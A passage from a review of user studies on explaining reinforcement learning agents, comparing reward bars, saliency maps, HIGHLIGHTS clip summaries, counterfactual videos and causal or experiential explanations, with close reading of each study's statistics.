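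R_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the agent's next action, whether random or not. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves, and the researchers used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent attacks an enemy, harms no friend, and has a current value of −5 for damage to friends. If its next action also has a value of −5, the new value is −4.95. If the next action is a random attack on a friend with a value of −60, the new value is −9.9, so one random mistake almost doubles the harm predicted for a harmless attack. The random attacks stopped after training, but the values still included their effect.

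The bars accurately showed these mistaken values, and the highest-scoring participant worked out how the error affected the agent's play. As the tank's health fell, the agent came to value its own destruction, because a longer life might force it to attack friends. It chose the largest and healthiest enemy in order to take more damage. Someone who only watched the game could easily have mistaken this for courage. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem by always using the action with the highest total Q-value as a′. They proved that, with this method, each part converges to its correct value when the agent keeps its values in a table.

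Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent tended to make suicidal attacks when its tank had little health left. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen saliency maps, which could show how strongly the tank's own health affected the agent's values. But about half of all participants had seen maps, so a split of 10 to five could easily be chance. So could the result for reward bars, which nine of the 13 people who wrote that the agent planned for future points had seen. There is stronger evidence that the bars helped people notice the agent's exaggerated fear. All eight people who noticed it had seen the bars, and the chance of that would have been less than 1 percent if the bars had made no difference. The researchers picked this example from 18 categories of comment, which makes a chance result more likely, but it has an obvious explanation, since only the bars showed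 the expected losses.

The 2020 version also examined whether experience with strategy games helped. In the control group, people who had played for at least ten hours tended to describe the agent better, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.31 among people with saliency maps, −0.02 among those with reward bars and −0.19 in the combined group. Perhaps bars give inexperienced people information that experienced players can work out for themselves. That would matter for end users, but the control group had only five inexperienced players and the combined group only four, so this needs a proper test.

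### Predicting the next attack

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group clearly improved as the session went on. Anderson and colleagues examined the decisions one by one because they thought effects in different situations would cancel out in an overall comparison. This produced some plausible explanations, but with 14 decisions and four groups, some patterns will appear by chance.

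Reward bars seemed to help most on maps with an enemy tank. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, and none of its six types of reward was for damaging or destroying one. Many people still expected it to attack the tank, because the tank was weak or was threatening a friendly city. On all three maps with enemy tanks, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. But on the hardest of these maps, only 19 people predicted the agent's choice correctly, 13 of whom had seen bars.

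At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Nobody who saw only reward bars predicted the first of these decisions correctly. A few people in the combined group did, and one of them considered both the tank's own health and the expected gains. At four other decisions, at least 75 percent of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy.

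At the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, the control group did best and the combined group worst. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. At the sixth decision, for example, a member of the control group correctly chose the enemy with the lowest health. A member of the combined group considered the tank's health, which units were friendly and which enemies were healthiest, and chose incorrectly.

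The person in the combined group may instead have mispredicted the agent by relying on a rule that was right in general but wrong at this decision, that the agent prefers healthy targets. The scoring system for descriptions rewarded people for writing this rule, so someone could earn full marks for describing the agent and still mispredict it. The overall pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the four groups were equally good at predicting the agent, the control group would come first and the combined group last at about one decision in 12. Three or more such results in 14 decisions would happen by chance about one time in ten.

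The team's summaries differ on whether reward bars helped with predictions. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) wrote that the bars helped more than saliency maps, though inconsistently. The team was more cautious in the 2020 version, calling it unclear whether bars helped. That caution seems justified, because a group with bars came first at only five of the 14 decisions. Two of the four groups had bars, so chance would have put one of them first about seven times. The group with only saliency maps also came first at five.

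People with reward bars often made predictions by imagining the next set of bars and choosing the attack with the best total. The reward-bar group did this 3.5 times per person on average and the combined group 3.3 times, compared with 1.0 for people who imagined the next saliency map. The reward-bar group also referred to the current game state less often than the other groups. They had learned to think in terms of the agent's rewards, but to predict well they also had to estimate the values correctly, and they may have looked less closely at the map while they tried.

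The researchers' scoring of predictions may have hidden some of the participants' understanding, because someone who chose the agent's second-best attack got zero, just like someone who chose its worst. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* that such scoring can make researchers miss real differences between groups, especially when an agent has many possible actions. They propose giving partial credit based on the value the agent assigned to the chosen action. If the agent valued its four attacks at 45, 40, −20 and −70, a person who chose the second would earn almost full credit. They applied their methods to the Four Towers predictions and to a new study of 86 people, in which the agent had 36 possible moves.

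### When explanations overwhelm people

Anderson and colleagues designed their explanations around four principles from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015). An explanation should be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the system, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important. It should let people learn gradually over many interactions, and it should not overwhelm them. These aims can conflict. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of a program that uses 10,000 features. An explanation that covers only the ten most important features is easier to follow but less complete. Explaining a neural network as if it were a simple decision tree makes the explanation less sound.

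Kulesza and colleagues tested their principles with a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The program showed people which words had led to each decision and let them correct it. The study had 77 participants, some of whom used a version without explanations. Those who had explanations scored 52 percent higher on a test of how the program worked, and the researchers found no evidence that using this version felt like more work. But the program started with only ten words, and the researchers had chosen a type of model that was easy to explain. People with explanations could also see a list of important words during the test, which may have raised their scores.

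The agent in Four Towers was much harder to explain completely. The combined group had 24 reward bars and four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group had only one row. At every decision, the combined group took longer than the control group's time plus the time each explanation added on its own. It also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with ten for the other three groups together. This was only about 4 percent of the combined group's decisions, so running out of time can't explain much of its performance.

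The 2019 version treats the extra time as a sign that the two explanations were harder to use together than separately. The 2020 version notes that the combined group also had four times as many rows of saliency maps to study. The additional maps may explain some of the delay. They also complicate the experiment's main result, because the combined group's better descriptions may be partly due to more detailed saliency maps, not only to seeing both kinds of explanation.

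The 2020 version also reports results from a standard workload questionnaire. Among people who saw any explanation, those with reward bars found the task more mentally demanding than those with saliency maps alone (p = .007), although there was better evidence that reward bars taught people about the agent. People who saw both explanations also felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of each would predict (p = .015).

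Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations when they need them. This would spare users unneeded explanations of easy decisions, but it assumes that people know when they don't understand. Many participants were confident, for good reasons, that the agent would attack an enemy tank. They were wrong, but people that confident might not ask for an explanation.

### How far the results apply

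Four Towers had only four possible attacks at each decision, whereas StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions, too many for anyone to read a set of reward bars for each. The game's simplicity let the researchers show every participant the same decisions, but it leaves open whether reward bars would help with a more complicated agent. Participants also saw only 14 decisions, which may have been too few to learn how to use the explanations.

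The participants weren't typical end users either. They came from one university, 78 percent had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and about half were studying engineering. Engineering students made up 39 percent of the control group but about two-thirds of the combined group. This imbalance probably explains only a little of the 23-point difference in descriptions. Even if engineering helped everyone as much as it seemed to help the control group, equal shares of engineering students would have narrowed the gap by only about four points. The researchers also assigned explanations by session, with up to six people in each, but analyzed each person as independent, which may make the results look slightly more certain than they are.

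Dodge and colleagues later concluded that no explanation in the experiment was clearly best. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no model of its game. They therefore built an agent for a simplified StarCraft II game that plans by predicting what each action would lead to. In a small study of 22 people, half saw its predictions as a branching tree and half saw only its evaluation of its immediate options. The group with the full tree made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the other group, though more comments don't necessarily mean better understanding. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the 11 without it.

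The team then tested whether people would learn more from the same explanations if they had a procedure to follow. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s. Participants wrote down what they thought should happen in the next few rounds, watched what did happen and explained why, then suggested how the agent could do better. The researchers asked people to look for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for those who had only the explanations. They also found more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from how people used them. However, the participants were again experienced players, and finding flaws is closer to a developer's job than an end user's.

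## Adding saliency maps or reward predictions to clips of behaviour

In Four Towers, the researchers chose which 14 decisions their participants would see. Explaining single decisions requires such a choice, because an agent may act thousands of times and most of those actions are dull. Researchers at the Technion in Israel and the University of Augsburg in Germany made the selection part of the explanation by showing people short clips of an agent at moments that a program had picked. They then tested whether adding saliency maps or reward bars helped people learn more. The teams shared members and asked similar questions, so their results allow a rough comparison between the two additions.

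### How HIGHLIGHTS picks clips

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published the program, called HIGHLIGHTS, in 2018. It treats a moment as important if a wrong move there would cost the agent a lot, and it measures this by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

At the Pac-Man junction, left was worth 7.6, right 6.56 and down 5, so the importance is 2.6. If Pac-Man later stood between a ghost and an open corridor, with the corridor worth 9 and walking into the ghost worth 0.5, the importance would be 8.5. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore rank the escape above the junction when choosing what to show.

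The program lets the agent play many games and calculates the importance of every state. It keeps a fixed number of clips, each including the moments just before and after an important state. Once the collection is full, a new clip replaces the one with the least important state, but only if the new clip's state is more important.

Selecting clips by importance alone can produce five nearly identical escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the collection, and replaces that state if the new one is more important. A new escape therefore mostly replaces earlier escapes, so less dramatic scenes can stay in the collection.

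Both versions rely on the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous may give all its actions similar values there, and HIGHLIGHTS will then leave out a moment that a user needs to see.

In the first tests, 88 people watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time and picked the better player from each pair. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) recounts that people chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with clips from random moments or from the start of play. They did better still with the diversity variant on the hardest pair. The tests compared HIGHLIGHTS only with other clips, and nobody had to judge the agents without seeing them.

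### Saliency maps on top of the clips

Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw clips from random moments of the agent's play, and two saw clips that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had picked. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, laid over the video in green, so the baseline was clips alone. The group with random clips and no maps comes closest to a control group.

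Huber and colleagues had to change how HIGHLIGHTS measures importance. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man has nine joystick actions, some of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions. Those agents had hardly explored the actions they avoided, so the Q-values could be arbitrarily low and the worst value meant little. The researchers instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions, which at the junction is 7.6 − 6.56 = 1.04. But if "left" and "up-left" have the same effect and the agent values both correctly, the gap is close to zero and the state counts as unimportant, even when going right would be fatal.

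They made the saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the chosen action's Q-value and distributes it backwards through the network. If a unit has a relevance of 10, and three units in the layer before it contributed 6, 3 and 1 to its activity, those units receive relevances of 6, 3 and 1. The process repeats until it reaches the pixels. In some layers, the team's version gives all 10 to the largest contributor, which makes the highlighted areas smaller and easier to take in. Scrambling the network showed that the maps depended on what it had learned, but not much on which action it chose. A map could therefore show what the agent was responding to, but explained little about why it went left instead of right.

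The three agents had learned from different rewards: the normal score, rewards only for power pills, and the normal score with an extra 100 points lost whenever a ghost caught the agent. For each agent, participants described its strategy and chose, from six objects, up to three that mattered most to the agent. They gained points for right choices and lost points for wrong ones. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

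| What participants saw | Score for choosing objects (three agents together) | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction after the first task (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random clips and saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

Choosing the clips well helped. People without maps chose objects better with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones (p = .008), and they picked the better agent more often (p = .014). With random clips, they picked the better agent barely more often than chance, even though they had watched both agents play. Each summary contained only five clips of about three seconds, so a few uninformative moments could take up much of it.

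Saliency maps made no significant difference to any of these results. With random clips, they seemed to help people pick the better agent (p = .062), but they halved the score for choosing objects. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved that score. A test of whether they lowered it would have given a p-value of about .035. That is not strong evidence after so many comparisons, but it is a reason to check for harm in another experiment.

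The most promising result for saliency maps came from the written descriptions. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also saw maps scored an average of 2.13, compared with 1.50 for those who didn't (p = .088). Most of this gain came from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. The scoring counted this as correct for all three agents, so someone could earn a point each time by reporting where the green patch was. Though true, the remark doesn't help a user tell an agent that hunts ghosts from one that only seeks power pills.

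Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the justifications they gave for their answers about strategy mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer of those they gave when comparing agents did. Some complained that the green area was hard to see in a video.

Others could see it but drew the wrong conclusion. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the whole maze, which they took to mean that it considered more information. Its attention was actually spread out because it hadn't yet learned what was important. People who knew about machine learning found the maps easier to interpret. In the main study, the few participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research picked the better agent more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group. Huber and colleagues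 suggest that raw saliency maps may be more useful for debugging than for end users.

### Reward bars in place of saliency maps

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), a new team that included three of the same four researchers, kept the design but replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition, which shows the parts of a Q-value as bars. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports one experiment with Ms. Pac-Man and another with a simulated car on a highway. The team recruited 164 people for each experiment and kept 159 in the first and 127 in the second after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

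The car earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane, and it lost points for crashing. The researchers trained four cars with different priorities. "Fast and Furious", for example, earned 8 for speed, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for the right-most lane. They also trained three Pac-Man agents, one that preferred normal pills, one that preferred power pills and one that preferred blue ghosts.

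There were again four groups, who saw either random or HIGHLIGHTS moments, with or without bars. The groups without bars again watched clips alone. The groups with bars saw a still image of the moment at the centre of each clip, with the bars underneath, because the team expected the bars to take time to read. The groups with and without bars therefore also differed in whether they saw video.

Participants compared the types of reward two at a time, saying which one the agent prioritised or that it prioritised neither. In both experiments, people who saw the bars answered significantly better than people who didn't. In Pac-Man, every comparison between a group with bars and a group without them gave p < .001. If each group had about 40 people, someone who saw bars with random clips would have outscored someone who saw random clips alone in roughly three out of four random pairings. On the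 highway, the p-values were between .014 and .018.

Choosing the moments well mattered less than it had in the saliency experiment. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips in Pac-Man (p = .002), but not significantly in the highway game. When people also had the bars, HIGHLIGHTS and random clips did not differ significantly in either game.

Septon and colleagues nevertheless think the combination helped in the hardest cases, where an agent's top two preferences were close. For "Fast and Furious", people who saw bars with HIGHLIGHTS moments were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for bars with random moments, 26 percent for HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars and 18 percent for random clips without bars. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so the clips alone seem to have misled people. Perhaps a car rewarded for speed has to change lanes so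 often that people think it is rewarded for changing lanes.

The team's other example, an agent that preferred blue ghosts, is weaker. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS moments recognised this preference 30 or 31 percent of the time, with or without bars, which is no better than guessing. People who saw random moments did worse, at 20 percent with bars and 12 percent without.

People barely noticed how much the bars had helped them. In Pac-Man, the two groups with bars and the group with HIGHLIGHTS clips gave average satisfaction ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although the groups with bars had understood the agents much better. The group that saw random clips without bars gave an average rating of 4.93. In the highway environment, the groups did not differ in satisfaction or confidence.

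### Why bars helped more than saliency maps

Septon and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference between the two studies. Bars show what the agent expects to gain, while users have to work out for themselves what a highlighted ghost on a saliency map means. The values in the bars are also part of the agent itself, which adds them up to choose an action, while saliency maps come from an analysis after training and may not reflect the agent's decisions faithfully. Finally, people could study the bars next to a still image, but had to follow the saliency maps' green patches through a video.

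The first reason fits the pilot studies, in which people saw the highlighting and misread it. The second is less convincing as an explanation of what people learned. People did learn from the altered pictures in the GANterfactual-RL study, which also came from an analysis after training and were often unfaithful, so an explanation evidently doesn't have to be built into the agent to teach people something.

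Still images can't fully explain the difference either. Iyer and colleagues and the Four Towers researchers also showed their saliency maps as stills, and neither team found a clear benefit. But a still image may help people read bars, and Septon and colleagues had no group that saw stills without bars. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that built-in explanations outperformed those added after training and that interactive images were more effective than videos. The switch from saliency maps to bars changed both the type of explanation and the format, so these two experiments can't show how much each contributed.

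The different results are hard to attribute to the games alone. The highway environment was new, but both teams used Ms. Pac-Man with online participants, and the bars had their clearest effect in that game. The two Pac-Man experiments still weren't identical, because their agents had learned from different rewards.

The studies asked participants different questions, which is a more serious rival explanation. Huber and colleagues asked which objects mattered and which agent played better, and neither answer can be read directly from a saliency map. Septon and colleagues asked which reward the agent cared about more, and the bars were labelled with those same rewards, so participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have been "too suited" to the task, though they raise this to explain why HIGHLIGHTS added so little.

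In Pac-Man, the bars were even more closely linked to the correct answers, which rested partly on the same kind of numbers that the bars displayed. The researchers couldn't infer an agent's preferences from the rewards they had set, because an agent rewarded equally for everything ends up preferring normal pills, which fill the maze. Instead, they observed each agent's actions and Q-values over several games. In the highway environment, where the preferences followed from the rewards, the evidence for bars was weaker but still significant.

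This means that the two studies exaggerate how much better bars are in general. Their result is still useful, because a passenger may well want to know whether a car puts speed before safety, and bars are a good way to show that. Four Towers is the fairer comparison, because everyone in it described the same agent and faced the same scoring system. Bars beat saliency maps in that experiment too, but by a much smaller margin.

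A better test would show two groups the same still images, one group with saliency maps and the other with bars. It would then ask both groups a question that neither explanation answers directly, such as what the agent would do in a maze with no power pills left.

### Showing what the other action would have led to

Bars show how much reward the agent expects from an action, but not what would actually happen. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, introduced a method called COViz that shows this as a video. It works in a simulator that can return to an earlier moment:

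1. At each state, save the simulation and find the agent's second-best action.
2. Force the agent to take that action, then let it follow its normal policy for a further few steps (the researchers recorded seven in all).
3. Return to the saved moment and let the agent take the action it preferred.
4. Show both futures in one video, with the real car in green and a red rectangle that splits off from it to mark where the car would have gone.

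The researchers first tried to pick moments by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. This worked badly, because the car often steered straight back after the forced action and the two futures looked almost the same. They therefore compared the states at the end of the two futures:

I(s) = |V(state after the chosen action) − V(state after the alternative)|

V is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a given state. If the car's choice leads to a state with a V of 40 and the alternative leads to one with a V of 31, the moment scores 9. The program shows the four highest-scoring moments that don't overlap too much.

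Amitai and colleagues tested COViz on the highway with three cars that had different priorities. In the first study, the 115 people left after exclusions judged which of two rewards each car prioritised, as in the study by Septon and colleagues. The 27 people in the baseline group, who saw clips alone, were right 31 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the 30 who saw COViz, 45 percent for the 31 who saw reward bars and 64 percent for the 27 who saw both COViz and bars.

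The combination was significantly better than each of the other three. COViz and bars did not differ significantly, and the researchers report no test of either one alone against clips alone, so it is uncertain whether a single explanation helped here, even though bars had outperformed clips on the same highway in the earlier study.

Amitai and colleagues write that participants did better than random guessing with either explanation alone. That holds if participants could also answer that the car had no preference, as in the earlier study, because guessing would then be right 33 percent of the time. But the sample question in their paper names only two rewards. If there were only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and only participants who saw both explanations together would have beaten it.

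The two explanations plausibly complement each other. A car that changes lanes to reach the right-most lane looks much like one rewarded simply for changing lanes, and the combination helped most with a car that was confusing in this way. The bars can separate the two rewards, while the video shows where each choice leads. One participant wrote that the explanations helped together but were confusing separately.

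However, the combined group also saw bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while the group without video saw them only for the chosen action. The combined group could therefore compare the rewards predicted for each action, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had recommended. Some of the improvement from 45 to 64 percent may come from this second set of bars and not from the video. Testing a group with both sets of bars but no video would have shown how much.

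In a second study, 49 people tried all three explanations, each with a different car. They were right 40 percent of the time with COViz, 48 percent with bars and 63 percent with the combination. This repeats the first study's pattern in new participants, but everyone saw the combination last, so practice could account for part of its lead. The first study avoided this problem by showing each person only one kind of explanation. The second study had no group that saw clips alone.

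These participants also ranked the explanations. Although they had answered best with the combination, 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and some found it too confusing. They gave the fewest correct answers with COViz, but 28 ranked it first. In the first study, the people who saw only clips understood the cars least but reported the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

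The Four Towers researchers had warned that giving people two explanations at once could overload them. In this study, some participants found the combination demanding, but it still produced the best answers. The difference may be because participants studied four moments per car and could return to the explanations while answering. Participants in Four Towers had much more to study at each decision, and their time was limited.

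The choice of moments also mattered for COViz. When the researchers repeated the experiment with randomly sampled moments, all the explanations helped if the moment was informative. When it was uninformative, people did worse than chance unless they had the combination.

COViz also chooses the alternative for the user, showing the agent's second-best action on the assumption that this is the most relevant comparison. A passenger who expected the car to brake may instead see what would have happened if it had changed lanes. Amitai and colleagues note that the method could let users pick the action, but they did not test this.

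## Answering "why not the action I expected?"

People often ask for an explanation because they want to know why an agent didn't do what they expected. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and Georgia Tech have built explanations that start from this question. These explanations refer to things in the agent's world, such as barracks, stairs or cups, and the researchers compared them with giving no explanation.

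### Tracing an action to its goal

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, base their explanations on a diagram of cause and effect. They use a simplified StarCraft II game in which the agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. Each node in the diagram is a quantity, such as the number of workers, and each arrow is an action through which one quantity affects another. Workers can build depots and barracks, which both affect how many marines the agent can train. The agent earns its reward when marines destroy enemy units and buildings.

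A person has to draw the diagram. While the agent trains, a program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation to each arrow. For example, an equation might predict the number of depots after the agent builds one.

Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks, and it builds another depot. The user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program follows the arrows from both actions to the rewards and uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. One of these conditions is having three depots instead of one. The program drops everything that is the same in both cases and uses the differences to explain that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It also leaves out the intermediate steps in a long chain, so the user sees only the immediate effect and the final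 goal.

The researchers tested these explanations on 120 people, 30 in each of four groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing. The groups with explanations could ask "why" or "why not" about any action and saw the answer in words next to the relevant part of the diagram. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They earned two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

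People given the causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, significantly more than the 8.53 averaged by the control group, which saw only the clips (p = .006). They correctly predicted 68 percent of the actions, compared with 53 percent for the control group. People given an older kind of explanation, which named a quantity that the action was likely to increase, averaged 8.97 points, significantly below the causal explanation group (p = .034) and barely above the control group. Apparently, knowing an action's effect didn't help people much if they didn't also know its purpose.

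Making the actions in the diagram finer-grained didn't help either. Participants who saw that version averaged 10.20, and their lead over the control group was not significant (p = .097). Participants who saw the standard causal explanations did not rate their own understanding or their trust in the agent significantly higher than the control group did.

These results may not show that participants understood the agent. The equations describe how the game works, not how the agent chooses, so, as *Distal Explanations* points out, the answers give reasons why an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent took it. Participants may have learned the rules of StarCraft II and assumed that the agent played sensibly. That assumption works for a competent agent, but it would mislead people about one like the Four Towers tank, whose exaggerated fear of harming its friends showed up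 only in its reward bars.

### Actions that make later actions possible

The follow-up study, *Distal Explanations*, addressed this problem and added a feature of people's own explanations of agents. In the 240 explanations that the researchers had collected, participants often mentioned what the agent would do later, for instance that it wanted barracks so that it could then train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. The later action, B, is the "distal" action.

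To match the agent's choices more closely, the researchers trained a small decision tree to imitate it. The tree chose the same action as the StarCraft II agent 97 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the older equations. For an agent that controlled a two-legged walking robot, the tree matched only 68 percent of actions and the equations 57 percent. A second network learned to predict the distal action from the agent's recent moves. If a user asks why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks, the new answer is that the agent has fewer units than it needs and that training a marine will enable it to attack.

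Ninety people tried the explanations in three scenarios: the usual battle, a rescue mission, and a building project that the participant and the agent had to complete together. Each person saw a different kind of explanation in each scenario and then made four predictions. In the building project, they had to say what they themselves should do next to help the agent. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would be right 33 percent of the time.

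| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Joint building project | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios. The evidence for the older causal explanations is weaker. They gave a significant advantage only in the battle, and only when each person's four predictions are treated as independent (p = .019). Comparing people's total scores instead gives p = .056. The benefit in the battle is probably real, because the gap of about 15 percentage points is the same size as in the first study, which used much the same game, but it may not extend to other tasks.

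Adding the distal action made a significant difference only in the joint project, where it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The paper does not establish why. Only the distal explanation named the agent's next action, which may be more useful to people who have to fit their own actions to it than to people watching a battle.

Both methods need a person to draw the diagram, which the researchers admit may be infeasible in larger domains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) removes part of this work by learning the arrows from the agent's experience. Someone still has to specify the quantities the arrows connect, and an agent that sees only pixels doesn't come with a ready-made list of them.

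### How strongly the stairs affect the agent

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022, revised 2025), Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues do not use the diagram. They argue that training discards the information users need. An agent may have learned to avoid the stairs because it lost points there, but its Q-values record only that some routes are worth less than others.

Their method preserves this information in extra networks called influence predictors, one for each source of reward. The predictors train alongside the agent on the same experience but don't affect what it does. The predictor for a source c learns a value U_c with the rule

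U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + γ max_{a′} U_c(s_{t+1}, a′)

where r^c_{t+1} is the reward from source c that follows action a_t, and a′ ranges over the possible next actions. This is almost the rule for an ordinary Q-value. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so U_c measures how strongly a source affects the agent, whether for good or ill. If stepping onto the stairs costs 1 point and γ is 0.9, the stairs have an influence of 1 on the step that leads onto them, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 a step before that.

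In reward decomposition, a reward bar shows the loss the agent expects if it follows its policy. If the agent can walk past the stairs without ever stepping on them, its bar for the stairs will be zero. An influence predictor instead assumes that the next action is always the one that leads most strongly to the stairs, so its value is high wherever the stairs are close. It can therefore point to a danger that the agent avoids, but it may also point to one that had little to do with the agent's choice.

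In the researchers' example, an agent goes down and around a wall to reach its goal, although the user expected it to go up, which looks shorter. When the user asks why it didn't, the system does the following:

1. It simulates the rest of the agent's route.
2. It simulates a second route, in which the agent goes up first and then continues as it normally would.
3. It averages each predictor's values along both routes. Suppose the stairs average 0.8 on the upper route and 0.5 on the lower one, while the goal averages 0.7 on both.
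4. It leaves out the goal, which doesn't distinguish the routes, and turns the difference in the stairs into a sentence.

The user reads that the agent would "fear falling down the stairs" if it went up, and that going down feels safer. Designers name the things that bring rewards and choose the wording. The agent only has a larger number for one route than for the other, and feels no fear.

The researchers also checked whether the predictors reflect the agent's behaviour. In a simple grid world, the action that scored highest after subtracting negative influences from positive ones matched the agent's choice 72 percent of the time. The match rose to 83 percent in places where at least one influence was above a low threshold, and to more than 90 percent at higher thresholds. So the explanations are most faithful where something important is nearby, which is where users are most likely to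 want them.

### Why two Q-values told people little

In a short, simple experiment, 81 participants recruited online saw an agent that had to reach a green square by going up or down past coloured shapes. Some of the shapes were dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. They predicted its route in three layouts and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group saw nothing more. Each of the other groups also received either an experiential explanation, a heatmap of the value the agent assigned to each position, or the average Q-value of both routes.

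The researchers rigged the first layout so that every participant began with a wrong prediction to correct. Whichever route a participant chose, the program made the shapes on it the dangerous ones, and those shapes stayed dangerous in the later layouts.

| Explanation | Second layout correct | Third layout correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
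| Heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Experiential explanations were significantly better than none, but not significantly better than Q-values or heatmaps. The groups had only about 20 people each. In the experiential group, 18 of 21 people got both predictions right, compared with 11 of 20 in the control group. If one more person in the experiential group had made a mistake, the difference between these two groups would not have been significant either.

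The ratings gave clearer results. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the agent at 4.38 with experiential explanations, compared with 3.28 with Q-values and 3.0 with heatmaps. Both differences were significant. In their written comments, 81 percent of the experiential group called the explanations useful, compared with 48 percent for Q-values and 32 percent for heatmaps. Experiential explanations had the highest average rating on every quality except trust.

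In one Q-value explanation from the study, participants read that going up had an average of 9.85 and going down an average of 9.69, and that higher was better. They already knew that the agent had gone up, so they learned from the numbers only that it preferred this action. They could not tell whether a gap of 0.16 was large. The main problem was that the numbers applied only to that layout, while "avoid the blue shapes" also applied to the next one.

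The reasons participants gave for their predictions fit this account. In the experiential group, 71 percent used the kinds of information the explanation contained, compared with 28 percent of those who saw Q-values and 21 percent of those who saw heatmaps. Like the control group, the Q-value and heatmap groups mostly reasoned from what the agent had done before.

However, the task favoured the experiential explanations, because participants needed to know only which shape was dangerous and the explanation named it. A fairer comparison would have included reward bars labelled with the shapes. The 2025 version also applies the method to Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, with 15 predictors for things such as finding iron or making a sword. In Crafter, the explanations cover only the strongest influences over the next few steps. The sum of the predictors matched the agent's own values to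 within about 3 percent, but the paper reports no results with people for this harder game.

### Picturing the situation the agent needed

Some of the same researchers later answered the question with a picture. In the coffee-making study described earlier, Singh and colleagues showed people what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do what they wanted.

The agent in that study had a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Many agents use one to practise without acting in the real environment. The researchers added a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the action and the state that followed. They trained it on the agent's own experience, in reverse order and without the rewards. When a user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts where it would have led. The reverse model then works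 back to the kind of state that would have led there, and the user sees a picture of that state. The method doesn't check that the agent would choose the action in the pictured state, so the picture can be wrong in the same way as those from GANterfactual-RL.

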